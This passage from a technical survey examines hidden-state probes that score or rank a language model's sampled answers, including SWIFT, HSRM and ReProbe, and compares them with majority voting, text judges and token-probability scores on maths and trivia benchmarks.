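5. Train the probe on most of the questions, and use the others to compare layers and to decide when to stop training.
6. For a new question, sample N candidates, score each one and return the highest.

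Labelling answers is difficult because a correct answer can be written in many ways. Li and Zhu first compared final answers with a program, which missed correct answers in unusual formats. They then had a language model check the candidates the program had not accepted against the reference answer. This changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels, nearly all of them from incorrect to correct. Factual answers vary even more in wording. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, estimated that requiring an exact match with the reference would miss between 60% and 81% of correct answers, depending on the type of question. A probe trained on such labels would partly learn to prefer one phrasing.

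The choice of training examples affects whether a probe learns to judge answers or questions. If the training set has one sampled answer per question, most of the right answers will come from questions the model can answer, and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe can then do well by detecting whether the model is reliable on the subject, much as a prompt-side probe does. If the wrong answers are made up rather than sampled from the model, the model will usually assign them low probability, so the probe might learn to measure probability instead of correctness.

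Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They kept mostly questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, then sampled at a high temperature until it also produced a wrong answer. This gave them one right and one wrong answer to each question, both written by the model. They did not test whether the alternatives do worse.

The choice of layer matters little. Guo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each solution to a MATH problem and trained a linear classifier on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time at every layer. Li and Zhu got their best results in the upper layers, but many layers worked. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), probes on the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B chose correct answers to trivia questions between 74.8% and 77.8% of the time.

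The token position matters more. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes at several positions. The table gives the probes' AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on sentences where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, and on school maths.

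| Token the probe reads | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe in the first row reads only the prompt, yet on trivia it does better than a probe at the end of the response. These figures pool answers to different questions, so only part of the AUROC in the third row would apply to choosing among candidate answers to the same question. Probing the exact answer also requires finding it in the text. Orgad and colleagues did this with a language model, which offsets some of the computation that a probe saves.

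### Judging a candidate alone or against its rivals

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the probe's scores are and that training tries to reduce. A *pointwise* loss looks at one candidate at a time. With $s$ for the score and $y$ equal to 1 for a right candidate and 0 for a wrong one, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$-\big[y\log\sigma(s) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))\big]$$

A *pairwise* loss takes a right candidate $i$ and a wrong candidate $j$ for the same question and looks only at the difference between their scores:

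$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

Suppose the right candidate scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1. The pairwise loss is 0.31, and the average pointwise loss is 0.72. If both scores fall by 5, to −3 and −4, the pairwise loss is still 0.31, but the pointwise loss rises to 1.53. Pointwise training therefore pushes the probe to get the general level of scores right for each question, and this can make up much of what the probe learns. In pairwise training, anything that all candidates for a question have in common cancels out. Questions whose candidates are all right or all wrong have no right-wrong pairs, so pairwise training doesn't use them.

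A filter with a fixed threshold needs scores that mean the same thing for every question, and pairwise training doesn't ensure this. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so a score of 2 can mean a probably correct answer to one question and a probably wrong answer to another. Best-of-N is unaffected because it only compares answers to the same question.

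The experiments don't settle which loss selects better. Li and Zhu trained the same network with both losses on candidates from Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, the pairwise version chose a correct candidate 85.9% of the time and the pointwise version 83.9%, with within-question AUROCs of 0.718 and 0.687. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.620 but accuracy barely changed (66.6% and 66.9%). Guo and colleagues found the pointwise loss slightly better on MATH, 57.5% against 57.0%, averaged over three models and three values of N. With 500 test questions, a half-point difference could easily be chance. The two teams also used different probes and very different amounts of data, 500 training questions for GSM8K in one case and 6,000 per benchmark in the other.

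Li and Zhu also tried a loss that trains the network to produce a complete ordering of the candidates. It did worse than the pairwise loss on both benchmarks. They point out that several candidates are often correct, and a complete ordering forces the network to rank some correct candidates above others for no reason.

### SWIFT, a weighted average over every token

Guo and colleagues call their probe SWIFT. It reads every token of the candidate at every layer. For token $t$, SWIFT joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector $h_t$ and computes two numbers from it, each with its own set of weights. One is a reward $r_t$, which says how much the token counts for or against the candidate. The other, passed through the function $\sigma$ above, is a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much attention the token gets. The candidate's score is the gated average of the rewards:

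$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For example, if three tokens have gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and rewards of −1, 2 and 3, the score is 2.5, whereas a plain average of the rewards would be 1.33. Dividing by the total of the gates keeps long candidates from scoring high just because they have more tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 33 layers, counting the one that turns tokens into vectors, and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe consists of two weights for each of these numbers, about 270,000 in total. A version that read only four of the 33 layers did almost as well, averaging 74.5% over three maths benchmarks against 74.6% for the full probe.

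Removing the gate lowered average accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%. In sample solutions that Guo and colleagues examined, the tokens with the largest effect were numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and the marker that ends the response. SWIFT thus seems to learn to pick out the kind of position that Orgad and colleagues needed a second model to locate.

On MATH, a single sample from Llama-3.2-3B was right 39.0% of the time. Choosing with SWIFT raised this to 49.8% with 4 candidates, 54.6% with 16 and 53.6% with 64. None of the six reward models in the comparison did better than 48.8% with any of these numbers of candidates.

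However, the comparison favoured SWIFT, because Guo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each benchmark and each language model, using that model's own solutions to 6,000 questions from the same benchmark. The reward models were off-the-shelf. Four of them had been trained on MATH and GSM8K data, but not on solutions by the models under test. To make the comparison fairer, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, Eurus-7B, on the same candidates as SWIFT. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, the fine-tuned Eurus-7B reached 42.2%, 47.0% and 46.6%, still well behind SWIFT. The next table gives averages over three language models and all three values of N.

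| Benchmark | Eurus-7B as released | Eurus-7B fine-tuned | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 84.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 46.5% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 50.8% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

Fine-tuning Eurus removed more than half of SWIFT's lead on every dataset except MATH, and nearly all of it on GSM8K. Much of SWIFT's advantage over ready-made judges therefore comes from training on the right data. SWIFT still leads after the fine-tuning, though it is about 25,000 times smaller than Eurus. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a more thorough version might have narrowed the gap further.

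The main comparison also leaves out majority voting, a strong alternative on MATH. In the tests by Kang and colleagues described earlier, a plain majority vote over 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy from 49.1% to 63.4%. SWIFT raised it from 47.2% to 62.6% with the same model and number of candidates. This comparison is rough because the temperatures and test questions differed, but it gives no reason to think that SWIFT beats majority voting where voting is possible.

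SWIFT can also work alongside a judge. One method ranks the candidates separately with SWIFT and with the judge, takes the worse of each candidate's two ranks, and selects the candidate for which that rank is best. Guo and colleagues found that combining the two scorers improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, but not noticeably on MATH. They think the two kinds of scorer catch different errors.

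### HSRM, one hidden state per reasoning step

Li and Zhu's HSRM (hidden-state reward model) uses hidden states from far fewer tokens. It cuts the candidate into steps at paragraph breaks and similar line endings, and keeps only the last-layer hidden state of the token just before each cut. This leaves at most 100 vectors per candidate. A small transformer, the same general design as a language model, relates the steps to one another, and the average of its outputs becomes a single score. Training uses the pairwise loss.

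Li and Zhu varied the input and kept the rest of the set-up similar to find out where the useful information lies. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, with eight candidates per question.

| Input | Accuracy | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Hidden state at every step, last layer | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| Hidden state at every step, top four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
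| Text and hidden states together | 86.2% | 0.707 |

Most of the gain comes from a single vector, the hidden state at the end of the solution. The text-only version is barely better than guessing, but Li and Zhu trained it from scratch with 2.6 million parameters, so it had to learn both English and arithmetic from solutions to 500 problems. The language model had already learned both, and its hidden states contain the results of that learning. The experiment shows that hidden states make it much easier for a tiny network to recognise correct answers, not that the text lacks the information. A large judge that can read well can get that information from the text.

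Li and Zhu's comparison with a 7-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, supports this interpretation. The judge scored about the same as HSRM on GSM8K and higher on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME, with its largest lead on AIME. HSRM had only 20 AIME problems to learn from, which may explain part of that lead. A model that reads text, with about 55 million parameters and trained on the same candidates, did no better than HSRM in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

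Increasing the number of GSM8K training problems from 25 to 500 raised HSRM's within-question AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716 and its accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2%. On MATH-500, the AUROC was only 0.596 even with 125 training problems.

HSRM still works when it is trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another. Li and Zhu trained it on GSM8K alone, or on MATH-500 alone, and tested it on OlympiadBench. It beat the 55-million-parameter text reader with every size of Qwen3 they tried, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and scored close to the 7-billion-parameter judge. This is useful for an operator with no labelled olympiad problems, but all three datasets are maths with checkable answers, and the tests used only one type of probe and one type of language model.

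All of these selectors leave many correct candidates unused. The following table shows HSRM's results with Llama models, again with eight candidates.

| Benchmark | Model | Text reader | HSRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.3% | 48.4% | 72.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.5% | 30.1% | 61.4% |
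| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 43.4% | 47.9% | 76.3% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 56.8% | 87.1% |

Reading hidden states instead of text adds 3 to 8 points here. HSRM still falls short of the oracle by 8 to 24 points on GSM8K and about 30 on MATH-500. Hidden-state probes also do not always beat very simple scores. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a selector using only surface features such as length picked a correct answer for 35 of 39 questions, while a hidden-state probe did so for 34.

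### Reading only the final answer of a thinking model

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on a reasoning model's candidate outputs for MATH-500, applying it either to every step of the text or only to the steps after the reasoning had ended.

| Model | Part of the text | Accuracy | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | everything | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | final answer only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
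| Qwen3-4B | everything | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | final answer only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

Leaving out the reasoning improved the ranking for both models, and greatly for the larger one. Li and Zhu's explanation is that a model often tries a wrong idea, then notices and corrects the error. A hidden state from the middle of that process may reflect the wrong idea even when the final answer is right, but the model has made its corrections by the time it writes the answer.

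Accuracy rose far less than AUROC, by under one point for Qwen3-4B. Within-question AUROC counts only questions with both right and wrong candidates. A model that is usually right has few such questions, so better ranking can change few choices, and the figure of 0.884 probably comes from a small number of problems.

### Factual questions

A short factual answer, such as a name, doesn't include working that a probe or a judge can check, as a maths solution does. Hidden states are therefore more useful for judging short answers than maths solutions if the model encodes the fact but doesn't reliably produce it.

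Orgad and colleagues gave early evidence that a probe can help choose the correct answer. They sampled 30 answers per question and returned the one their probe scored highest. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 63% of trivia questions correctly with greedy decoding, 67% with majority voting and 71% with the probe. They also sorted the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers.

| Pattern of the 30 answers | Majority vote | Probe |
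|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with some errors | 99% | 89% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 50% | 78% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | 0% | 53% |
| Many different answers, right at least once | 38% | 56% |

The probe can pick correct answers that voting never would. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct. But the first row shows that the probe sometimes picks a rare wrong answer when most of the model's answers are right. Such questions are common enough for these mistakes to cancel much of the gain.

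The probe's benefit varies from model to model. With the base version of Mistral-7B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, the probe was right on 62% of the trivia questions and the vote on 65%. On school maths, the probe beat the vote by 13 points with Mistral-7B-Instruct, but both scored 91% with the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues present the selection test as a way to study the model, not as a method for reducing errors.

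Gekhman and colleagues extended the idea to 1,000 samples per question. Their roughly 1,700 questions asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represents a musician. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe on one layer. For each question, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured the share of pairs in which each scoring method ranked the correct answer higher, which is close to within-question AUROC. The probe beat every score based on token probabilities for all three models and all four kinds of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms.

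One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, but the probe scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every BMW answer. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, and the researchers had added it to the list of answers.

Better ranking led to only a modest improvement in the answers a user would get. These are averages over the three models.

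| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Candidate with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Candidate with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Same probe, with the reference answer added to the candidates | 32.0% |
| Oracle | 44.3% |

The probe beat the vote by 1.7 points and closed about a ninth of the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle. One reason most of the gap remains is that best-of-N succeeds only if a right answer ranks first, and a probe can order most pairs correctly but still rank a wrong answer at the top. Another is that the oracle's score includes lucky guesses. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the answers the probe missed are lucky guesses, which can't be identified from what the model knows.

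The row with the added reference answer points to a different limit, which is that a selector can choose only among answers the model has produced. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, but the model had never produced it.

A newer test finds even less benefit. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares a probe with majority voting over 32 answers from Qwen3-14B.

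| Dataset | Majority vote | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Entity questions | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 7.7% | 7.4% | not given here |

The probe scores higher in two comparisons, by less than a point each time, and lower in two, once narrowly and once by 3.4 points. For short factual answers that a program can group by meaning, the evidence favours trying a vote first.

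### Scoring each step

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe that scores each reasoning step as the model writes it, whereas the probes described so far give one score to a finished candidate. For each token, the probe takes either the hidden states of all layers or the top logits together with attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each of the five preceding tokens. A small transformer processes these inputs, and the probe averages the results within each step and then estimates the probability that the step is correct. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters.

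Step labels are harder to get than labels for final answers, since a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. Ni and colleagues had a language model label the steps in about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 maths problems, showing it the correct final answer. One version used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the labeller, and the other used the same model that had written the solutions. The labelling cost about 200 dollars. Because wrong steps are rare, the training loss gives them extra weight.

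Ni and colleagues tested how well the probe finds wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's outputs. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which works well when errors are rare. A perfect score is 1, and scoring steps at random gives roughly the fraction of steps that are wrong.

| Scorer | Maths | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Self-certainty | 0.156 | 0.401 |
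| Best step-scoring judge (7 billion parameters) | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Probe on hidden states, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| Probe on hidden states, labels from the model itself | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The probe did slightly worse than the best judge on maths, which both had been trained on, and better on planning and general knowledge, which neither the probe nor most of the judges had been trained on. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the labels for this test, so a probe trained on its labels might have scored higher by reproducing its labelling patterns. This is unlikely to explain the results, because the version trained on the model's own labels did better.

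A selector can use step scores in two ways. In best-of-N, it reduces each candidate's step scores to one, often by taking the lowest, as lowest-group confidence does with windows. In *beam search*, it chooses among partial solutions while the model is still writing. Ni and colleagues kept five partial solutions, sampled five possible next steps for each, and continued with the best five of the resulting 25. They report that the probes also match or beat much larger judges in both uses, especially outside maths.

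### What a probe saves and what a text judge still offers

HSRM's weights take up 4 to 7 megabytes of memory, and those of the 7-billion-parameter judge about 15 gigabytes. However, the hidden states can also take up a lot of space. Llama-3.1-8B produces about 135,000 numbers per token across all layers, so at two bytes each, a candidate of 1,000 tokens fills 270 megabytes. SWIFT doesn't need to store them when it scores a candidate, because it can update the two sums in its formula after every token and discard the vectors. HSRM needs less than a megabyte per candidate for a model of that width. Training takes more space because the operator usually stores hidden states for thousands of candidates.

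The savings matter most on small devices. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a light verifier that reuses the model's cache, the vectors it keeps for earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. The verifier's scores weight each candidate's vote. With a compressed 7-billion-parameter model and two candidates per problem on MATH-500, the weighted vote was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% for greedy decoding and 70.0% for a plain vote. A plain vote ties when the two candidates disagree, so even a modestly accurate score is useful.

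Judging candidates by their text brings large gains when an operator has the budget for a strong judge. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language-model judge raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT. It also raised the share of bugs solved on a benchmark of real software bugs from 23.5% to 33.0%. No one has run SWIFT or HSRM on the same candidates, so these figures don't measure the difference between the two approaches. But they come from the kind of hard problem on which HSRM fell behind a judge of only 7 billion parameters. An operator could use both, with a probe to discard weak candidates using little compute and a judge to choose among the few that remain.

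## Why a good error detector can be a poor selector

Several of the probes in the previous section separated right from wrong answers well, yet on factual questions, using them to select answers worked little better than a majority vote. The main reason is that questions differ in difficulty. A probe can reach a high AUROC by distinguishing the questions a model can answer from those it can't. This doesn't help with selection, which compares candidate answers to a single question.

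### Two questions, twenty candidates

Suppose a model writes ten candidates for an easy question and gets nine right, then writes ten for a hard question and gets one right. A probe scores every candidate for the easy question 0.9 and every candidate for the hard question 0.1. The probe is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the candidates it scored 0.9 are right and 10% of those it scored 0.1 are right.

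Overall there are ten right candidates and ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs. A tie counts as half a success in AUROC.

| Right candidate | Wrong candidate | Pairs | Higher score | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | right candidate | 81 |
| easy question | easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| hard question | hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
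| hard question | easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong candidate | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is therefore 90/100, or 0.90. Only 18 of the pairs compare candidates for the same question, and all 18 are ties, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. On each question, best-of-N has to break a ten-way tie at random. It is right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as drawing one sample, while the oracle would be right on both questions.

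A larger test set makes the problem harder to notice. With 500 questions of each kind, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.90, but only 9,000 of the 25 million pairs, or 0.04%, would consist of candidates for the same question. A pooled AUROC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between different questions.

However accurate it is, a prompt-side probe behaves like the one in this example, so an operator can use it to refuse a prompt but not to choose between candidates. A response-side probe can have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The network mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the hidden states on a candidate's tokens contain information about the prompt. If the prompt's difficulty is the easiest thing to read from those states, training will produce a probe that mostly measures difficulty.

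### A vote weighted by confidence

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a similar example to argue that calibration is the wrong test for a score used to choose among answers. They propose *within-question discrimination*, which pairs each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and measures how often the right one has the higher score. It pools the pairs from all questions, whereas the within-question AUROC used so far is averaged over questions. With 30 samples per question, a question with 15 right answers contributes 225 pairs and a question with 29 contributes only 29, but both would count equally in an average over questions.

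They tested this measure on a voting method of their own, confidence-informed self-consistency. The software obtains a confidence $c_i$ for each candidate and gives its answer a vote with the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting for the vote, separate from the sampling temperature. A very high $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, which gives a plain majority vote. As $T$ approaches zero, the candidate with the highest confidence gets nearly all the weight, which gives best-of-N. In the pen puzzle, the right answer of 5 cents has one candidate, scored 0.8, and the wrong answer of 10 cents has two, scored 0.7 and 0.4. At $T = 1$, 10 cents wins by 3.51 to 2.23 (before dividing by the total). At $T = 0.1$, 5 cents wins by 2,981 to 1,151. The best $T$ depends on the scale of the scores, and Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned it on 10% of their questions.

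They compared four sources of confidence, using nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters and four reasoning benchmarks. For two of these, the model writes down its confidence, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. The third is the probability of the whole response, adjusted for length. The fourth is Kadavath and colleagues' method, but with the probability of "1" instead of "True".

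The table also gives the *expected calibration error* (ECE), where zero is perfect. The researchers sort answers into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a bin's average score is 0.8 and 70% of its answers are right, its gap is 0.1.

| Source of confidence | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
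|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Written, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares the ten samples used in a weighted vote with the number a plain vote needs for the same accuracy. The best-calibrated score saves the fewest samples, while ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by samples saved. Four methods are limited evidence for judging a measure, but the result fits the arithmetic of the two-question example.

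The best method saves many samples but improves accuracy only slightly. With ten samples, its accuracy was 1.1% higher in relative terms than that of a plain vote. A plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match that accuracy, because voting improves slowly as samples are added.

A reader can also see part of the signal. Two people who did not know the confidence scores looked for weak reasoning in 90 responses and found it in 67% of those with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence.

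### A well-calibrated probe that ties with the vote

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports the clearest case of a probe that detects errors well but selects poorly. The researchers asked two reasoning models to state a confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer. They also trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the final answer, using only trivia questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with 1,000 questions per dataset and ten answers to each.

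| Dataset | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | Pooled AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Entity questions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

Across both models and all four datasets, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. The probe was much weaker at ranking answers to the same question, with a within-question AUROC over all datasets of 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B.

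Answer frequency, in the last column, is the share of candidates that give the same answer, which is what a majority vote uses. Its overall figures were 0.637 and 0.669, so the probe ranked candidates no better than a count of matching answers. This explains the near-ties between probe and vote in the previous section's table for Qwen3-14B. The results were similar for Ministral-3-8B with 32 candidates. On TriviaQA, the probe's choice was right 71.7% of the time and the vote's 72.8%, while oracle accuracy was 84.4%. On the other datasets, the probe and the vote were within a percentage point of each other.

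A within-question AUROC of 0.65 is a weak basis for choosing. With one right and one wrong candidate, choosing the higher-scoring one is correct 65% of the time. When only one of ten candidates is right, it has to outscore the other nine. If the scores of right and wrong candidates follow bell curves of equal width, this happens about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick.

The training data probably contributed to the weakness. The probe for Qwen3-14B learned from 9,987 answers to about 10,000 questions. With roughly one answer per question, a probe can learn to score the questions instead of the answers.

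Another experiment suggests that the differences between the probe's scores for answers to the same question carry little information. The researchers fine-tuned models to state the probe's score as their own confidence. One version learned each answer's own score, and another learned the average score of 20 answers to the question. On the three datasets not used for training, the version that learned averages had the lower calibration error, 0.099 against 0.113 for Qwen and 0.089 against 0.140 for Ministral.

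Confidence may still be useful as a weight in a vote. When the fine-tuned Qwen model gave 16 answers to each trivia question, the most confident answer was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the answer chosen by a plain vote and 79.1% for the one chosen by a confidence-weighted vote. The 0.5-point gain from weighting the vote is small enough to be chance.

The probe also misses errors that the model repeats. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers asked each question with its options in four different orders. On some questions, the model usually gave the same wrong answer whatever the order, so only about 4% of its answers to these questions were right. The probe's average score for these answers was 0.67.

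They then applied the trivia probe to MATH-500 without retraining it. The ranking transferred, with a pooled AUROC of 0.864, but the probability scale did not. The calibration error was 0.398 even though 94.4% of the answers were right, so the scores must have been far too low. The researchers attribute this to the model's lower accuracy on trivia, where it was right only 73% of the time. A threshold filter tuned on trivia would therefore discard many correct maths answers. Best-of-N needs only the ranking, but the AUROC pools answers to different problems, so it doesn't establish that the probe can choose among solutions to one problem.

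### Removing difficulty from the test

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, asked two models each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time. This removed most of the effect of difficulty. On such questions, a probe that detects only difficulty does no better than guessing.

Servedio and colleagues first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's accuracy of 83% with Llama 2 7B on simple true and false statements. Many of the false ones are absurd, such as a claim that zebras move by flying. When the researchers used harder false statements, to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, accuracy fell to 77%.

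On the model's own trivia answers, probes trained on other trivia answers were right only 56% to 59% of the time, depending on the layer. The range was almost the same for the other model, OPT-6.7B. Adjusting the cut-off did not improve accuracy.

This is strong evidence that results on artificial statements overstate how well a probe can judge a model's own samples, but weaker evidence about how well current probes could choose among them. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and Servedio and colleagues classified answers one at a time instead of picking the best of ten. Their probes also read the last token of the answer, although other work has found that probes work better when they read the exact words of the answer.

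### Comparing probes with simpler scores

A probe that ranks candidates better than chance may still rank them no better than length, formatting or token probabilities would. An operator can get these signals without storing hidden states or training a probe.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes the comparison mentioned earlier, which covers 39 questions from a synthetic logic task. A looped model that runs its layers four times for each token wrote four answers to each question, and every question had both right and wrong answers. Surface features, mainly length, the presence of a final-answer line and whether the text hit the length limit, picked a correct answer for 35 questions. A hidden-state probe did so for 34, and a random pick would be right on 23.

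Unreadable candidates explain this tie. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one candidate had no readable answer, often because the model ran out of space. For 26 of those, avoiding unreadable candidates was enough to guarantee a right choice. In a second test, on 32 questions where all four candidates had readable answers, the probe was right 27 times, the surface features 24 times, and a random pick would be right about 21 times. This favours the probe, but a lead of three questions could easily be chance.

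Another test on the same task used only the first 48 tokens of each answer, before the model had stated a conclusion. On a set of harder questions, adding hidden states to token log-probabilities raised the pooled AUROC by 0.153. When the comparison also included facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, the gain fell to 0.053, and the uncertainty range included zero. Much of the hidden states' apparent advantage therefore overlapped with information about how difficult the question was.

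However, the hidden states did better than log-probabilities at comparing answers to the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for log-probabilities combined with facts about the question. But the information was also in the text, since a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75% and a fine-tuned language model that read them reached 72%.

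The probe seems to have detected how early an answer reached its conclusion. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It may not detect other kinds of wrong answers. It ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school maths and 57% on the logic task with a related model, and neither result is clearly better than guessing.

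### How much the logits already contain

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared hidden states with the model's final scores for "YES" and "NO". They gave a model premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion followed in half of the 1,200 trials, and in the other half a small edit had made it invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES in all the trials, so it was right in exactly half of them.

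A probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions, and so could the *logit margin* (the logit of YES minus the logit of NO). The table gives the pooled AUROC for both.

| Model | Logit margin | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The logit margin achieved 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing in the smallest model and 98% in the largest. The smallest model always answered YES because every margin was above zero, even for invalid conclusions. Moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Best-of-N doesn't use a cut-off, so a selector could rank outputs by the margin without any correction.

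The result doesn't transfer directly to choosing among samples. The researchers made the wrong conclusions by editing right ones, whereas a selector compares texts that a model wrote freely. The margin also requires asking the model a yes-or-no question about each candidate, so it is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' method than to the log-probability of the candidate's own tokens. Some conclusions were also implausible even without the premises, since a probe given only the conclusion had an AUROC of 0.817.

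A second task removed such clues. An ant makes several moves on a grid, and the model must classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. The wrong positions came from other paths, so they looked exactly like right ones. On short paths, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704, a larger gap than on the logic task. On longer paths, the figures were 0.538 and 0.581. Hidden states therefore helped most when the model had computed part of the answer but its output barely reflected this. They helped less when the model had computed almost nothing, because the probe then had little to detect.

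Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to ordinary use. Ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For a 4-billion-parameter model, with careful labels and a strict definition of correctness, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Combining the two added nothing. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to see.

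The results also depended on how answers were labeled. With labels based on matching keywords, the probes were only slightly behind the text features, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.870. Villuri and colleagues point out that a keyword label depends partly on how an answer looks, so anything related to the answer's appearance will seem to predict correctness.

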